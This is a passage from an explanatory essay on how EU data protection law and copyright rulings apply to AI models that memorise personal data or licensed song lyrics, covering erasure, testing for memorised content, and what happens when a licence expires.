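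The Opinion also considers models that a developer built by processing personal data unlawfully. If the finished model is anonymous, the EU's data protection rules don't apply to its later use, and the earlier breach shouldn't make that use unlawful. If the model still holds personal data, the breach may affect later use, depending on the case. Another company that deploys the model is expected to check whether its developer obtained the data lawfully. Authorities can impose fines, restrict the processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. They can also order the developer to erase the model itself if lesser measures won't work and the order is proportionate.

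People in the EU can also ask a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. Deleting a record from the training files keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the existing one. If the existing model still gives out the data, the developer can block those outputs, try to make the model unlearn the data, or retrain without it. Blocking is quick, but anyone who has the weights can remove the block, and unlearning may leave material that other prompts bring back. A sensible test of erasure would use several kinds of prompt and repeat them after unrelated fine-tuning. It would check whether particular information can come out of the model, which is also the issue in the court cases. It wouldn't require calculating what share of the model's behaviour came from one person's data.

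### When a licence ends but the model stays in use

Suppose a publisher licenses 10,000 song lyrics to a developer for three years. The developer trains a model in the first year and still sells access to it in the fifth. A well-drafted contract would cover this, for instance by requiring the developer to retire the model or renew the licence, or by allowing it to keep using the model without training on the lyrics again. If the contract doesn't cover it, the developer's right to keep selling access may depend on what the weights contain.

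Under the Munich court's reasoning, a lyric that the model has memorised is a copy for as long as the model exists, so storing the weights in Germany after the licence ends could infringe copyright. A lyric that left only a slight statistical trace wouldn't be a copy. If the developer tested all 10,000 lyrics and found 40 that the model reproduces, it would need to renew the licence for those 40, remove them or replace the model. Under the High Court's reasoning, a model that holds no copies isn't an infringing copy, so any remaining duty would have to come from the contract.

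These duties don't involve dividing an output among its sources. A model can contain full copies of two songs, and finding the second doesn't reduce the first songwriter's claim. The table compares these duties with a royalty on each output.

| Duty | What someone has to establish | Does it need shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop storing a memorised work, as in the Munich cases | The model can reproduce the work or a distinctive part of it | No |
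| Apply data protection law to the model | Someone could plausibly obtain a person's data from it | No |
| Erase personal data from the model | The data no longer come out under a demanding test | No |
| Stop using memorised works when a licence ends | Which licensed works the model can still reproduce | No |
| Retire the model when a licence ends, under the contract | The developer trained the model on the licensed works | No |
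| Pay a royalty on each output | How much each work contributed to that output | Yes |

A test for copies in the weights still needs rules for which prompts to use, how many attempts to make, how long a match must be and whether a few altered words matter. Copies of a song on other websites complicate this test less than they complicate royalties, because the test only has to show that the song is in the weights, not which page it came from. But if the developer had another licensed source for the same lyric, the parties might still argue about which licence covers the copy.

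Instruction tuning can hide books that a model still holds in its weights, as it did in Llama-3.1-405B, so a publisher who tests only the released chatbot could miss them. A contract can prevent this by giving an independent tester access to the pretrained weights, or to a copy fine-tuned for the test, before the licence runs out.
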